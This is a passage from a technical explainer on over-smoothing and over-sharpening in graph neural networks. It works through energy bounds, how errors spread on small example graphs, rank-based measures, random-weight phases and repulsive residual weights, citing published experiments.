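- For aggregation, write each feature column as a sum of eigenvectors of $P$. An eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ and coefficient $c$ contributes $(1-\mu)c^2$ to the energy, and aggregation multiplies $c$ by $\mu$. The preserved pattern has $\mu = 1$ and contributes nothing. Every other contribution falls by a factor of $\mu^2$, which is at most $\lambda^2$.
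- Multiplying by $W$ lengthens the difference between two rows by at most $\|W\|$, so it raises the squared difference by at most $\|W\|^2$.
- ReLU gives the same result whether the division by $\sqrt{1+d}$ comes before or after it, and it never widens the gap between two numbers. No term in the sum can therefore grow. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of erasing them, has both properties. Tanh and the sigmoid lack the first, so for them the step works only when all degrees are equal.

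The weights' singular value is squared in Cai and Wang's theorem but not in Oono and Suzuki's, because energy is a squared quantity and distance is not. Both give the same condition for decay, $\|W\|\lambda < 1$. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (Zhang, Higham and colleagues, 2025) restates the energy inequality without the square, and this version fails on the star. The features $(0, 1, -1, 0, 0)$ have energy 1. Aggregation halves the two nonzero leaf values and a single weight of 3 triples them, giving $(0, 1.5, -1.5, 0, 0)$ with energy 2.25. This equals the bound with the squared weight, $9 \times 0.25$, but exceeds the bound with the unsquared weight, $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$.

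Cai and Wang's statement also needs a small correction. They compute the decay factor from the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, $I - P$, which misses cases where $P$ has a strongly negative eigenvalue. Suppose eight nodes form two groups of four, with each node linked to every node in the other group. With self-loops, $P$ has eigenvalues 1, 0.2 and −0.6. Their method gives a factor of $0.2^2 = 0.04$, but if one group has the value 1 and the other −1, the energy falls only to 0.36 of its previous value. Oono and Suzuki's $\lambda$ uses the eigenvalues' absolute values and gives the correct factor.

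### What the theorems imply for an error

These results about a network's features also apply to errors. If the faulty run and the clean run both approach the preserved pattern, so does their difference, because the difference between two multiples of a pattern is another multiple of it. The error's distance from the pattern is at most the sum of the two runs' distances. So when $\|W\|\lambda < 1$, the disagreement part of any error fades, even in a network with ReLU.

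The theorems set no such limit on the shared part, whose fate depends on the weights. On the star there are three ranges:

- If $\|W\|$ stays below 1 by a margin, the features themselves shrink to zero, and so does every error.
- If $\|W\|$ is between 1 and 2, disagreement fades while the shared part can persist or grow.
- If $\|W\|$ is 2 or more, the theorems make no prediction.

Suppose a network uses mean aggregation with self-loops, a weight of 1.5 and the usual starting values, which are all positive, so ReLU changes nothing. After ten layers, an error of 1 at the hub grows to about 22 at every node, and the hub's error differs from the leaves' by only 0.0003. A measure of smoothness would show almost complete collapse, even though the error has grown and spread to every node.

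ReLU complicates the split between shared and disagreement parts when features lie on both sides of zero. If two nodes hold 3 and −3 before ReLU, and a shared error raises both by 1, the outputs change from 3 and 0 to 4 and 0. The error is then 1 at the first node and 0 at the second. ReLU has removed part of the shared error and turned part of the rest into disagreement, which later averaging spreads again.

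### Where a single node's error settles

The mean rule with self-loops makes the limit easy to compute. On the star, the hub's new value is the average of all five nodes' old values, and each leaf's new value is the average of its own old value and the hub's. With a weight of 1, errors of 1 change as follows.

| Layers | Hub error: at the hub | Hub error: at each leaf | Leaf error: at the hub | Leaf error: at that leaf | Leaf error: at other leaves |
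|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.350 | 0.140 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.395 | 0.158 | 0.245 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0.390 | 0.382 | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.139 |
| Limit | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

Differences between leaves halve in every layer. The difference between the hub and the average leaf shrinks faster, to 0.3 of its size, and changes sign in each layer, so the hub's error alternates above and below its limit.

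The limits are $5/13$ and $2/13$ because averaging preserves the sum of each node's error times its degree, counting the self-loop. Under the mean rule, a node's new error times its degree is the sum of the old errors in its neighbourhood, including its own. Adding this over all nodes counts each old error once for every neighbourhood its node belongs to, which is the node's degree, so the total doesn't change. A hub error of 1 starts with a total of 5. In the limit all five nodes have the same error, and their degrees add up to $5 + 4 \times 2 = 13$, so that error must be $5/13$. A leaf error of 1 starts with a total of 2 and ends at $2/13$.

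For the mean rule, the part of an error that lasts is its degree-weighted average. The earlier split into a plain average and a remainder does not predict this limit, because it gives both errors the same shared part, 0.2. When the error starts at the hub, some of what the split counts as disagreement becomes shared error, and the opposite happens when it starts at a leaf.

In any connected graph, an error of 1 at node $v$ settles at every node to $v$'s degree divided by the sum of all degrees, counting self-loops. Errors at high-degree nodes therefore leave more behind. On Cora, an error in the best-connected paper (degree 169 with its self-loop) would leave about 85 times as much as an error in a paper of the same component with one neighbour (degree 2). Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,278 edges. If these formed a single connected component, the error from the best-connected paper would settle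 at about 1.3% of its original size at each node. Its Euclidean norm over all nodes would be 0.66, compared with under 0.01 for the one-neighbour paper's error.

With the GCN's symmetric normalisation, a hub error still ends up larger than a leaf error, but the final error is uneven across nodes. An error of 1 on the star's hub settles at 0.38 on the hub and 0.24 on each leaf, with a Euclidean norm of 0.62. The same error on a leaf settles at 0.24 on the hub and 0.15 on each leaf, with a norm of 0.39.

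An error also can't settle unless the graph has self-loops or some other odd cycle. Guan and Shi (2025), in *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy*, give the example of four nodes in two pairs, with each node linked to both nodes of the other pair. Without self-loops, values of 1 on one pair and 0 on the other swap places in each layer, and the energy never falls. The same swapping is why the hub's error moved back and forth between hub and leaves in the star without self-loops.

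### When a uniform shift changes predictions

A uniform shift affects predictions only if the classifier has a fixed cut-off. Most classifiers do, since they apply the same trained weights to each node separately.

The star starts at its usual values, with leaves at 12 in one class and 8 in the other. Without an error, the hub stays at 10 under the mean rule with self-loops and the leaves approach 10 from both sides, so 10 is the natural cut-off between the classes. We then add an error of 1 to the hub.

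| Layers | Clean leaves | Leaves after the hub error | Last two leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 and 8 | 12 and 8 | correct |
| 1 | 11 and 9 | 11.5 and 9.5 | correct |
| 2 | 10.5 and 9.5 | 10.85 and 9.85 | correct |
| 3 | 10.25 and 9.75 | 10.65 and 10.15 | wrong |

The shift at the leaves is smaller after three layers than after one, but the predictions change because the distance from each class to the cut-off has shrunk from 2 to 0.25 while the shift has stayed near 0.4. Any positive hub error would eventually change the predictions, since the shift approaches a fixed value and the class signal approaches zero. An error of 0.1 takes six layers to do so. The two classes remain separable throughout, and moving the cut-off would restore every prediction, but a trained network keeps the cut-off it learned.

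Smoothing also exposes the network to errors that arrive late. After ten layers, the two classes of leaves differ by 0.004. A new error of 0.01 at one leaf in the last layer is more than twice that gap, and no further averaging follows to shrink it. In the first layer the same error would have been 400 times smaller than the gap between the classes. (Averaging can also reduce random noise faster than it reduces the class signal, so a few layers may help before more layers hurt.)

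### Why the weights cannot undo it

Averaging shrinks the class signal, and with one feature, larger weights cannot restore it relative to the shared error, because a weight multiplies both. On the star, a layer with weight $w$ multiplies the shared part by $w$ and the differences between leaves by $0.5w$, so the shared part doubles relative to the class signal for any non-zero $w$.

Roth (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, proves a version for any number of features and calls the effect shared component amplification. Take an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ and length 1. Place it in each feature column in turn, apply the layer $PHW$ without a nonlinearity, and add up the squared sizes of the results. Aggregation multiplies each result by $\lambda_i$. The weights turn the chosen column into a row of $W$ spread across the output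 columns, so the sum is $\lambda_i^2\|W\|_F^2$, where $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For two eigenvectors, the weights cancel and the ratio of the sizes is

$$\frac{|\lambda_i|}{|\lambda_j|}$$

After $L$ layers, even with different weights in each, the ratio is $|\lambda_i|^L/|\lambda_j|^L$. On the star, ten layers increase the preserved pattern relative to differences between leaves by a factor of 1,024. Roth calls this imbalance component dominance. Together, the two effects cause rank collapse, in which every feature column approaches a multiple of the same pattern, so extra columns add no information. Over-smoothing is the case where that pattern is smooth. With another aggregation matrix, the columns can collapse onto a pattern that differs sharply between neighbours.

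Roth's ratio describes all feature columns together, and weights can still treat particular columns differently. Suppose each node on the star has the usual feature and a second feature equal to 1 everywhere. Weights that subtract ten times the second feature from the first turn $(10, 12, 12, 8, 8)$ into $(0, 2, 2, -2, -2)$, which removes the shared part and keeps the class signal. Roth's limit theorem allows for such exceptions, but when the initial features are drawn at random from a bounded range, the probability that another pattern competes with the preserved one goes to zero with depth. Training fits the weights to the features, so the random draw does not describe a trained network exactly.

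The exception helps much less with errors. If the hub's first feature is 1 too high, the same subtraction doesn't remove the error, because the second feature has no matching error to cancel it. Weights could remove the shared error only by ignoring the first feature, which would also remove its class signal. They can remove a shared error without losing the signal only when the two lie along different combinations of features.

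Roth shows that avoiding the fixed ratio requires more than one propagation matrix, each with its own weights. One simple way is to give each node's own features a separate weight. With a weight of 1 on the aggregated features and −1 on the node's own, a layer multiplies the shared part by $1 - 1 = 0$ and a difference between leaves by $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Such combinations can also make differences grow with depth, which is called over-sharpening.

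### Do the features shrink or align?

The Dirichlet energy can fall because the features align with the preserved pattern or because they shrink while their pattern stays the same. Cai and Wang noted in a footnote that "over-smoothing" is strictly a misnomer for what they proved, because their bound concerns the energy and not the energy divided by the squared size of the features. Roth gives the extreme example of a network that only multiplies every node's features by a number between 0 and 1 and never exchanges messages, which would count as over-smoothing if energy were the only test.

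Roth tested this on Cora with three architectures, each with 128 layers and random weights. The features' size and energy fell to zero together. When Roth doubled all the weights, neither reached zero, but the two still moved together, so the energy was tracking size. The relative energy, which is the energy divided by size, behaves differently. For a linear GCN that uses the same symmetric weight matrix in every layer, on a connected graph with an odd cycle, it goes to zero for almost all starting features, however large the weights are.

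Collapse reduces the effect of errors only if they shrink faster than the class signal. On the star graph with a weight of 0.5, the shared error halves with each layer, but the class signal falls to a quarter, so the error doubles relative to the signal.

A second source of confusion is that researchers use the name "Dirichlet energy" for different measures, as *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures* (Bison and Sperduti, 2025) points out. The plain version sums squared differences between neighbours' features and is zero when all nodes have equal features. The version in Cai and Wang's theorem first divides each node's features by $\sqrt{1+d}$, where $d$ is the node's degree. On the star, features of 1 at every node have a plain energy of 0 and a degree-normalised energy of 0.27. The pattern that the GCN preserves has a plain energy of 2.7 and a normalised energy of 0.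 Unless all nodes have the same degree, both energies are zero only when all features are zero.

If the plain energy goes to zero in a GCN, the features have therefore shrunk to zero, which is not evidence that they have aligned. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) proposes that over-smoothing happens because GNN updates shrink the features. Bison and Sperduti regard such conclusions as artefacts when they come from measuring normalised models with the plain energy. Similarly, an error whose plain energy vanishes in a GCN on an irregular graph has disappeared, but if only its normalised energy vanishes, it may have settled into the preserved pattern at any size.

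Guan and Shi generalise the energy to higher-order differences, which give more weight to sharp changes between neighbours, and prove that all these measures are equivalent on a fixed connected graph. In their experiments on Cora, the second-order version, measured before any training, fell below $10^{-14}$ at 256 layers. Zhang, Higham and colleagues object to this common kind of test because small initial weights alone can cause the decay.

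### Rank as an alternative measure

Zhang, Higham and colleagues propose measuring how many independent patterns the features contain. The exact count, the rank of the feature matrix, jumps between whole numbers, so they use two smooth substitutes. The numerical rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after rescaling them to sum to 1. Two equal singular values give 2 on both measures, while values of 10 and 1 give a numerical rank of 1.01 and an effective rank of 1.36. Multiplying all features by the same nonzero number doesn't change either measure.

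They trained GCNs and graph attention networks on seven datasets at eight depths from 2 to 24 layers, with ten networks for each combination of architecture, dataset and depth. They subtracted 1 from the ranks so that collapse corresponds to zero, then correlated test accuracy with the logarithm of each measure.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.91 |
| Numerical rank | 0.84 |
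| Dirichlet energy, relative to feature size | 0.40 |
| Mean average distance | 0.16 |
| Dirichlet energy | −0.72 |

The mean average distance is the average cosine distance between neighbours' feature vectors, so it depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. The negative sign for the Dirichlet energy means that it tended to be higher in the deeper, less accurate networks, whereas over-smoothing by that measure would make it lower. The GCN on Cora kept only 27% of its two-layer accuracy at 24 layers.

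The rank measures track the loss of accuracy well, but each correlation is based on only eight depths, and anything else that worsens with depth would also correlate with accuracy. For example, a network that fails to train can lose both rank and accuracy without smoothing being the cause. The accompanying theorem covers less than the experiments, proving only that the numerical rank goes to 1 for linear GCNs with random weights and for certain networks whose features all stay positive.

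Rank also doesn't measure the size of a shared error. If the clean and faulty features approach different multiples of the preserved pattern, both have a rank near 1, but the error between them can be any size.

### Is the danger overstated?

Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, argue that over-smoothing matters little in practice. They tuned and trained a plain GCN and three designs that counter over-smoothing, at depths from 2 to 64 layers, on seven node-classification datasets. One of these designs, GCNII, mixes a share of the initial features back into every layer. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on three of the datasets.

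| Dataset | Model | 2 layers | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 77.1 | 74.3 | 36.0 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Cora | GCNII | 76.3 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| PubMed | GCN | 87.7 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 79.3 | 40.5 |
| PubMed | GCNII | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| Roman-Empire | GCN | 41.5 | 27.3 | 18.7 | 16.5 | 14.6 |
| Roman-Empire | GCNII | 56.9 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 58.0 |

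GCNII avoids the collapse but gains almost nothing from 62 extra layers. Kormann and colleagues conclude that distant nodes contain little information about the labels in these datasets, so preventing over-smoothing can help little. On Roman-Empire and on Photo, a product network, the GCN's accuracy fell before its mean average distance did, which is hard to explain if smoothing caused the fall. On Cora, both fell at eight layers. The Dirichlet energy of their trained GCNs did not decay exponentially as expected. Kormann and colleagues suggest that the feature vectors were turning towards one another while growing longer, which agrees with the negative correlation in Zhang, Higham and colleagues' experiments.

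These results are good evidence that deep message passing is unnecessary on common benchmarks, but a plain GCN still loses more than half its accuracy on Cora between four and eight layers. The comparison with GCNII cannot isolate the cause of this loss, because adding the initial features back limits smoothing, lets the network rely less on distant nodes, and gives the training signal a shorter path to the early layers, all at the same time.

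Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* that earlier work confused over-smoothing with vanishing gradients, in which the training signal that tells early layers how to change becomes too weak to be useful. They attribute vanishing gradients to the weights and the activation function rather than to aggregation, which would make this a problem of deep networks in general.

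*Backward Oversmoothing* (Keriven, 2025) describes how aggregation also smooths the prediction errors that training sends back through the layers, because they pass through the same propagation matrix. With a nonlinearity, forward and backward smoothing interact, and the backward errors stop differing between nodes at the middle layers. Once the last layer has trained, the gradients vanish at every layer and learning stops. Weights large enough to counter the smoothing could in principle reach a lower loss, but ordinary training from ordinary initial weights generally does not find them.

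In Kormann and colleagues' experiments, the plain GCN was most accurate at two layers on all seven datasets. On a large graph, two layers rarely bring an error to its limit because distant nodes have not yet exchanged any information. Near a hub, however, two layers are enough to spread much of the error. On the star, a hub error of 1 becomes 0.44 on the hub and 0.35 on every leaf after two rounds of averaging, while each round halves the differences between leaves.

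## When do differences between nodes grow with depth?

When $\|W\|\lambda$ is below 1, the over-smoothing theorems guarantee that differences between nodes fade with depth. Above 1, the theorems don't determine whether differences fade or grow. Researchers have described two ways they can grow. One combines large random weights with an activation function that levels off. The other needs weights that push neighbours apart and a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

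### Large random weights

Epping, René and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth*, studied GCNs whose weights are random. They draw each entry of $W$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s/n$, where $n$ is the number of features per node. The number $s$ is the weight variance, and it decides most of what follows. Their propagation matrix is

$$P = I - \frac{g}{d_{\max}}(D - A)$$

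with $g$ between 0 and 1. Each node gives every neighbour a weight of $g/d_{\max}$ and keeps the rest for itself, so equal values stay equal, as under the mean rule. Their activation function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve with slope 1 at zero that levels off at −1 and 1.

Before $\sigma$ acts, each feature of a node is a sum of $n$ random terms. As $n$ grows, the values at all nodes approach a joint normal distribution with mean 0, which makes the network a Gaussian process. The covariance matrix $K$ then describes it completely. Its entry for nodes $u$ and $v$ is the average product of their values, $h_u$ and $h_v$. Without bias terms, one layer turns $K$ into

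$$K' = s\,P\,C\,P^\top, \qquad C_{uv} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(h_u)\,\sigma(h_v)]$$

The average squared difference between the features of $u$ and $v$ is $C_{uu} + C_{vv} - 2C_{uv}$, so this recursion gives it for any two nodes at any depth without simulating networks.

When all nodes agree, every entry of $K$ has the same value $k$. The rows of $P$ sum to 1, so a layer leaves the nodes in agreement. To test whether this agreement survives a small disturbance, Epping and colleagues write $K = k + \Delta$ and keep only the terms proportional to $\Delta$. Each layer then multiplies $\Delta$, which has one entry for each of the $N^2$ pairs of nodes, by a fixed $N^2 \times N^2$ matrix. If all the matrix's eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, small differences fade and the network over-smooths. If the largest exceeds 1, small differences grow, which Epping and colleagues call the chaotic, or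 non-oversmoothing, phase.

With this symmetric $P$, differences between nodes grow with depth when $s\lambda^2\chi > 1$. In each layer, the weights multiply squared differences by $s$ on average, aggregation by at most $\lambda^2$, and the activation function by $\chi$. Here $\lambda$ is again the largest absolute eigenvalue of $P$ other than 1, and $\chi$ is the activation function's mean squared slope at the values the nodes share.

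The simplest example in the paper has five nodes, each linked to all the others. For $g = 0.1$, a node keeps 0.9 of its own value and takes 0.025 from each of the other four. Aggregation then shrinks any difference to 0.875 of its size, and the recursion gives these factors per layer:

| Weight variance $s$ | Mean squared slope $\chi$ | Squared difference between nodes | Squared shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
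| 0.9 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.07 | 1.40 |

The threshold for differences between nodes is about 3.3. This is well above $1/0.875^2 \approx 1.3$ because larger weights push the features towards the flat ends of the curve, where $\chi$ is small. A larger $g$ mixes the nodes more strongly and raises the threshold. When Epping and colleagues ran the recursion for 4,000 layers over a range of $s$ and $g$, the computed boundary matched the predicted one. The distances in random networks with only 200 features per layer also matched the predictions.

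### Where the growth stops

Differences grow at the rate in the table only while they are small. Once the features reach the flat parts of $\sigma$, the function compresses them and the distances settle. In the five-node example with $s = 4$, the average squared difference between two nodes settles at about 0.20, whether it starts at 0.001 or at 1. This value depends on the graph, the weight variance and the activation function, but not on the input features. In the chaotic phase, the network therefore also loses information about the input eventually, although the nodes stay distinct.

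If each layer multiplies a small departure from the final state by $\mu$, about 37% of the departure is left after $-1/\ln\mu$ layers, a number called the propagation depth. The propagation depth is about six layers for $\mu = 0.85$ and about 100 for $\mu = 0.99$. A graph network has a separate propagation depth for each eigenvalue. At the threshold, one eigenvalue reaches 1 and its propagation depth becomes infinite, so networks near the threshold keep information about their input the longest.

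After the original features are lost, distances between nodes can still reflect the graph's structure, and a classifier can use that pattern. Epping and colleagues generated a random graph of 100 nodes in two communities, with more links inside each community than between them. At $s = 1.3$, all distances between nodes went to zero. At $s = 2$ they did not, and nodes in different communities ended further apart than nodes in the same one. On smaller graphs of 20 nodes, half of them labelled, the prediction error in the over-smoothing phase rose to the level of chance within a modest number of layers. In the chaotic phase it stayed below chance beyond 1,000 layers. Near the threshold, the best depth was about 15 layers.

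On Cora, the threshold is about 1. The eigenvalue test takes too much computation for a graph of that size, so the threshold was found by raising the weight variance until the final distances were no longer zero. The low value fits the formula. Cora's maximum degree of 168 keeps each neighbour's weight in $P$ below 1/168, so a layer barely mixes the nodes. With $s$ set 0.1 above the threshold, accuracy rose with depth up to 100 layers and reached that of the original GCN. Because each layer mixes so little, 100 of them carry far less information between nodes than 100 ordinary GCN layers would.

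None of these experiments trained the hidden layers. The Gaussian process predicts unknown labels by conditioning on the known ones, and in the finite networks gradient descent adjusted only the readout, the final linear map from features to labels. The results show that a deep random network can keep its node features distinct, but they don't establish whether a fully trained one does.

### What happens to an error in this phase?

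The recursion can also track the error between a clean run and a faulty one if we treat the runs as two copies of the graph, with the same weights and no edges between them. An error shared by all nodes is then a difference between the copies, which aggregation cannot reduce because no messages pass between them. The factor $\lambda^2$ therefore drops out, leaving $s\chi$, the last column of the table.

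For any weight variance above 1, this factor exceeds 1. So in the five-node example, when the variance is between 1 and 3.3, the nodes agree within each run while the two runs drift apart. At $s = 2$, the average squared gap between the runs settles at about 0.70 at every node, which is what two unrelated inputs would give. The size of the original error affects only how many layers this takes. A readout fitted to the clean run would be useless on the faulty one, even though a measure of over-smoothing would show both runs collapsing normally. Above 3.3, the disagreement part of the error grows as well.

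All of this depends on an activation function that levels off. ReLU does not, and it multiplies both the squared features and the small squared differences by $s/2$ on average. Aggregation then shrinks the squared differences relative to the squared features by a factor of $\lambda^2$, whatever the weight variance. Zhang, Higham and colleagues prove the same for linear GCNs with random weights. Large weights alone can increase absolute differences, but the shared part of the features grows faster unless something limits it.

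With the usual symmetric normalisation, Epping and colleagues also found that distances between nodes were larger when the weight variance was higher. This is weaker evidence, since larger weights can increase these distances by enlarging the preserved, degree-dependent pattern, even if everything else about the nodes is lost.

### Repulsive weights

Differences can also grow without any randomness, through the sign of the weights. Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies*, analyse a linear network with a residual connection,

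$$H' = H + PHW$$

where $W$ is symmetric and the same in every layer, and $P$ is the symmetric normalisation without self-loops.

Suppose two linked nodes have one feature each, with starting values of 1.05 and 0.95. $P$ gives each node the other's value, and $W$ is a single number $\omega$, so $h' = h + \omega Ph$. Each step multiplies the mean of the two values by $1 + \omega$ and their difference by $1 - \omega$.

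| Step | Mean, $\omega = -0.5$ | Difference, $\omega = -0.5$ | Mean, $\omega = 0.5$ | Difference, $\omega = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 7.6 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 5.8 | 57.7 | 0.0001 |

With $\omega = -0.5$, each node subtracts half of its neighbour's value, which shrinks what the two values have in common and increases their difference. After ten steps the nodes hold about 2.9 and −2.9. The network is linear, so errors grow and shrink by the same factors. If one node starts with an error of 0.1 and the other with none, their errors differ by 0.1, and after ten steps the errors are about 2.9 and −2.9.

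In a larger graph, each eigenvalue $p$ of $P$ and each eigenvalue $w$ of $W$ give a component of the features that one layer multiplies by $1 + wp$. The preserved pattern has $p = 1$, and sharp changes between neighbours have negative $p$. A positive $w$ therefore favours smooth patterns and acts as attraction between neighbours, while a negative $w$ favours sharp ones and acts as repulsion. Let $w_+$ be the largest eigenvalue of $W$, $w_-$ the most negative one, and $p_{\min}$ the most negative eigenvalue of $P$. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that for almost every input the sharpest pattern comes to dominate when

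$$|w_-|\,|p_{\min}| > w_+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad |w_-| < \frac{2}{1 + p_{\min}}$$

This is called over-sharpening, or high-frequency dominance. The second condition rules out weights so negative that the preserved pattern flips sign in every layer and grows faster than the sharp pattern. If $w_+$ exceeds $|w_-|\,|p_{\min}|$, the network over-smooths instead.

Over-sharpening also loses information, because every pattern but one becomes negligible in comparison. On the star, the remaining pattern is $(2, -1, -1, -1, -1)$, which contrasts the hub with the leaves. With $\omega = -0.5$, it grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, while differences between leaves stay the same. After ten layers, a hub error of 1 has become about 29 at the hub and −14 at every leaf, but the two classes of leaves are still only 4 apart. A classifier with a fixed cut-off would fail, as it did under over-smoothing.

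### Why the residual connection matters

Without the residual connection, the factor is $wp$ instead of $1 + wp$, so the sign of $w$ no longer affects its magnitude. For example, when three nodes are all linked to one another, $P$ has eigenvalues 1 and −0.5. With $\omega = -0.5$ and a residual connection, each layer multiplies the mean by 0.5 and differences between nodes by 1.25. Without the residual connection, it multiplies the mean by −0.5 and differences by 0.25. The mean's factor is then twice as large in magnitude as the differences' factor for any nonzero $\omega$.

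Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that linear networks with symmetric weights and no residual connection over-smooth in this way for almost every input if the graph has an odd cycle. A graph of two linked nodes has no odd cycle, so neither the mean nor the difference outgrows the other.

Self-loops also weaken repulsion. If both linked nodes have one, as in a GCN, $P$ replaces both their values with the average, which removes any difference between them. The residual connection then restores the original difference, whatever the value of $\omega$.

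The exact limits no longer hold once the network includes a nonlinearity. For activation functions that never reverse a number's sign, the paper proves the weaker result that the same energy of attraction and repulsion keeps falling in the continuous version of the network. Negative eigenvalues still push neighbours apart, but the proof does not establish which pattern dominates.

### Do trained networks enter either regime?

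Di Giovanni and colleagues trained the linear residual network on real graphs and examined its weights. Homophily is roughly the share of a node's links that lead to nodes of the same class.

| Dataset | Homophily | $w_+/\lvert w_-\rvert$ after training | Relative energy, last layer ÷ input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| PubMed | 0.80 | 2.43 | 0.35 |
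| Cora | 0.81 | 9.58 | 0.19 |

Repulsion was stronger than attraction on the two graphs with low homophily, so training adapts the weights to the task. But the relative energy fell on all four graphs, so the features became smoother from input to output even where repulsion dominated the weights. Differences grow most clearly when the trained network runs for many more layers than usual. In that test, seven of nine graphs over-smoothed and two over-sharpened.

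*Hodge Spectral Concentration in Simplicial Complex Neural Networks* (Liao, Krahn and colleagues, 2026) extends the diagnosis to simplicial complexes, which add filled triangles and larger groups to a graph's nodes and edges. Features on edges have three competing patterns instead of two, and the learned weights give a growth rate for each. The researchers trained linear networks on the same complex and inputs, changing only the labels. In all three tasks built around a particular pattern, that pattern had the highest growth rate, though sometimes by a narrow margin, such as 0.652 against 0.600. Running the trained network for 4,096 steps confirmed the prediction. Because the labels came from the eigenvectors of the network's own propagation matrices, the test shows that training can reach each regime but does not show that ordinary tasks lead there.

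In their second experiment, the models predicted the paths of ocean drifters around Madagascar. All 30 models with a propagation matrix resembling a normalised adjacency matrix favoured the pattern corresponding to the smooth one on nodes. Of 30 models that could not amplify that pattern, 26 favoured one sharp pattern and four favoured the other. The choice of propagation matrix thus limits which patterns a model can learn to favour. With tanh as the activation function, the networks mostly stayed in the predicted regime but sometimes did not reach its limit.

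There is much less evidence that ordinary training leads to the chaotic phase. Park and colleagues point out that common software libraries start graph networks with Glorot initialisation, which scales random weights according to the layer's width. For layers of constant width, this amounts to a weight variance of 1, at or below the thresholds that Epping and colleagues computed. With ReLU, it also halves the average squared feature in each layer, even before accounting for aggregation. Training could in principle increase the weights afterwards. Epping and colleagues argue that a noisy form of gradient descent can move a network from one phase to the other, but they did not track a standard network through training in their experiments.

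Most measurements of trained networks suggest that differences between nodes shrink with depth. *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing* (2025) tracks the average squared distance between nodes during training and finds that a rapid early fall in this distance, together with shrinking singular values of the weights, precedes poor accuracy. In *Stable Transformers for Graph Generation*, Miglior, Gravina and Bacciu (2026) studied graph transformers, which use attention to let all nodes exchange information. As they added layers, the eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its responses to small input changes, moved towards zero. Small errors would fade in such a network, but so would the differences between nodes that it needs to generate a graph.

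The separately trained GCNs of Zhang, Higham and colleagues are a partial exception, since absolute differences between their nodes tended to grow with depth even as the rank of their features collapsed. This growth resembles the effect of large weights in a network without saturation more than the chaotic phase.

### When growth helps

Repulsion suits heterophily, where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. Suppose the two linked nodes belong to different classes, so that their difference is the class signal. With $\omega = -0.5$, each step multiplies the signal by 1.5 and the shared error by 0.5, so the shared error falls to a third of its previous size relative to the signal. The disagreement part of an error grows as fast as the signal, so it gets larger without making the classes harder to tell apart. With $\omega = 0.5$, the shared error triples relative to the signal at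 each step.

Di Giovanni and colleagues compared a standard GCN with two residual networks that can produce repulsion, one linear and one nonlinear. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Homophily | GCN | Linear residual | Nonlinear residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.11 | 60.8 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Wisconsin | 0.21 | 51.6 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 42.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
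| Chameleon | 0.23 | 62.6 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| PubMed | 0.80 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.5 |

The gains are large where homophily is low and small where it is high, as the theory predicts. Repulsion probably explains only part of them. Six of the nine graphs have low homophily, but only two of the nine over-sharpened in deeper networks, so at least four low-homophily graphs gained without over-sharpening. The residual connection also preserves each node's own features, which helps whenever the neighbours are misleading.

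*Graph Hopfield Networks* (2026) isolates the push between neighbours more directly, using a model with an adjustable term that pulls neighbours together when positive and pushes them apart when negative. On four heterophilic datasets, a slight push of −0.01 to −0.05 improved accuracy by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points over no interaction. These are modest gains on small graphs. Texas and Cornell have 183 nodes each, so one point is fewer than two nodes. A stronger push clearly reduced accuracy. In one version of the model, accuracy on Cornell fell from 77.0% at −0.01 to 61.9% at −0.3.

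## When does averaging neighbours add more noise than it removes?

Averaging a node's neighbours reduces random error in the features, but it also pulls the classes together unless every neighbour belongs to the node's own class. A round of averaging therefore helps a classifier only if it reduces the noise by a larger factor than it reduces the class signal. Most work on this question defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared class signal divided by the variance of the noise.

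### Independent errors and errors with a common cause

Suppose a node averages $d$ neighbours. Each neighbour's feature has a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum is made up of $d$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $d(d-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $d^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{d}\right)$$

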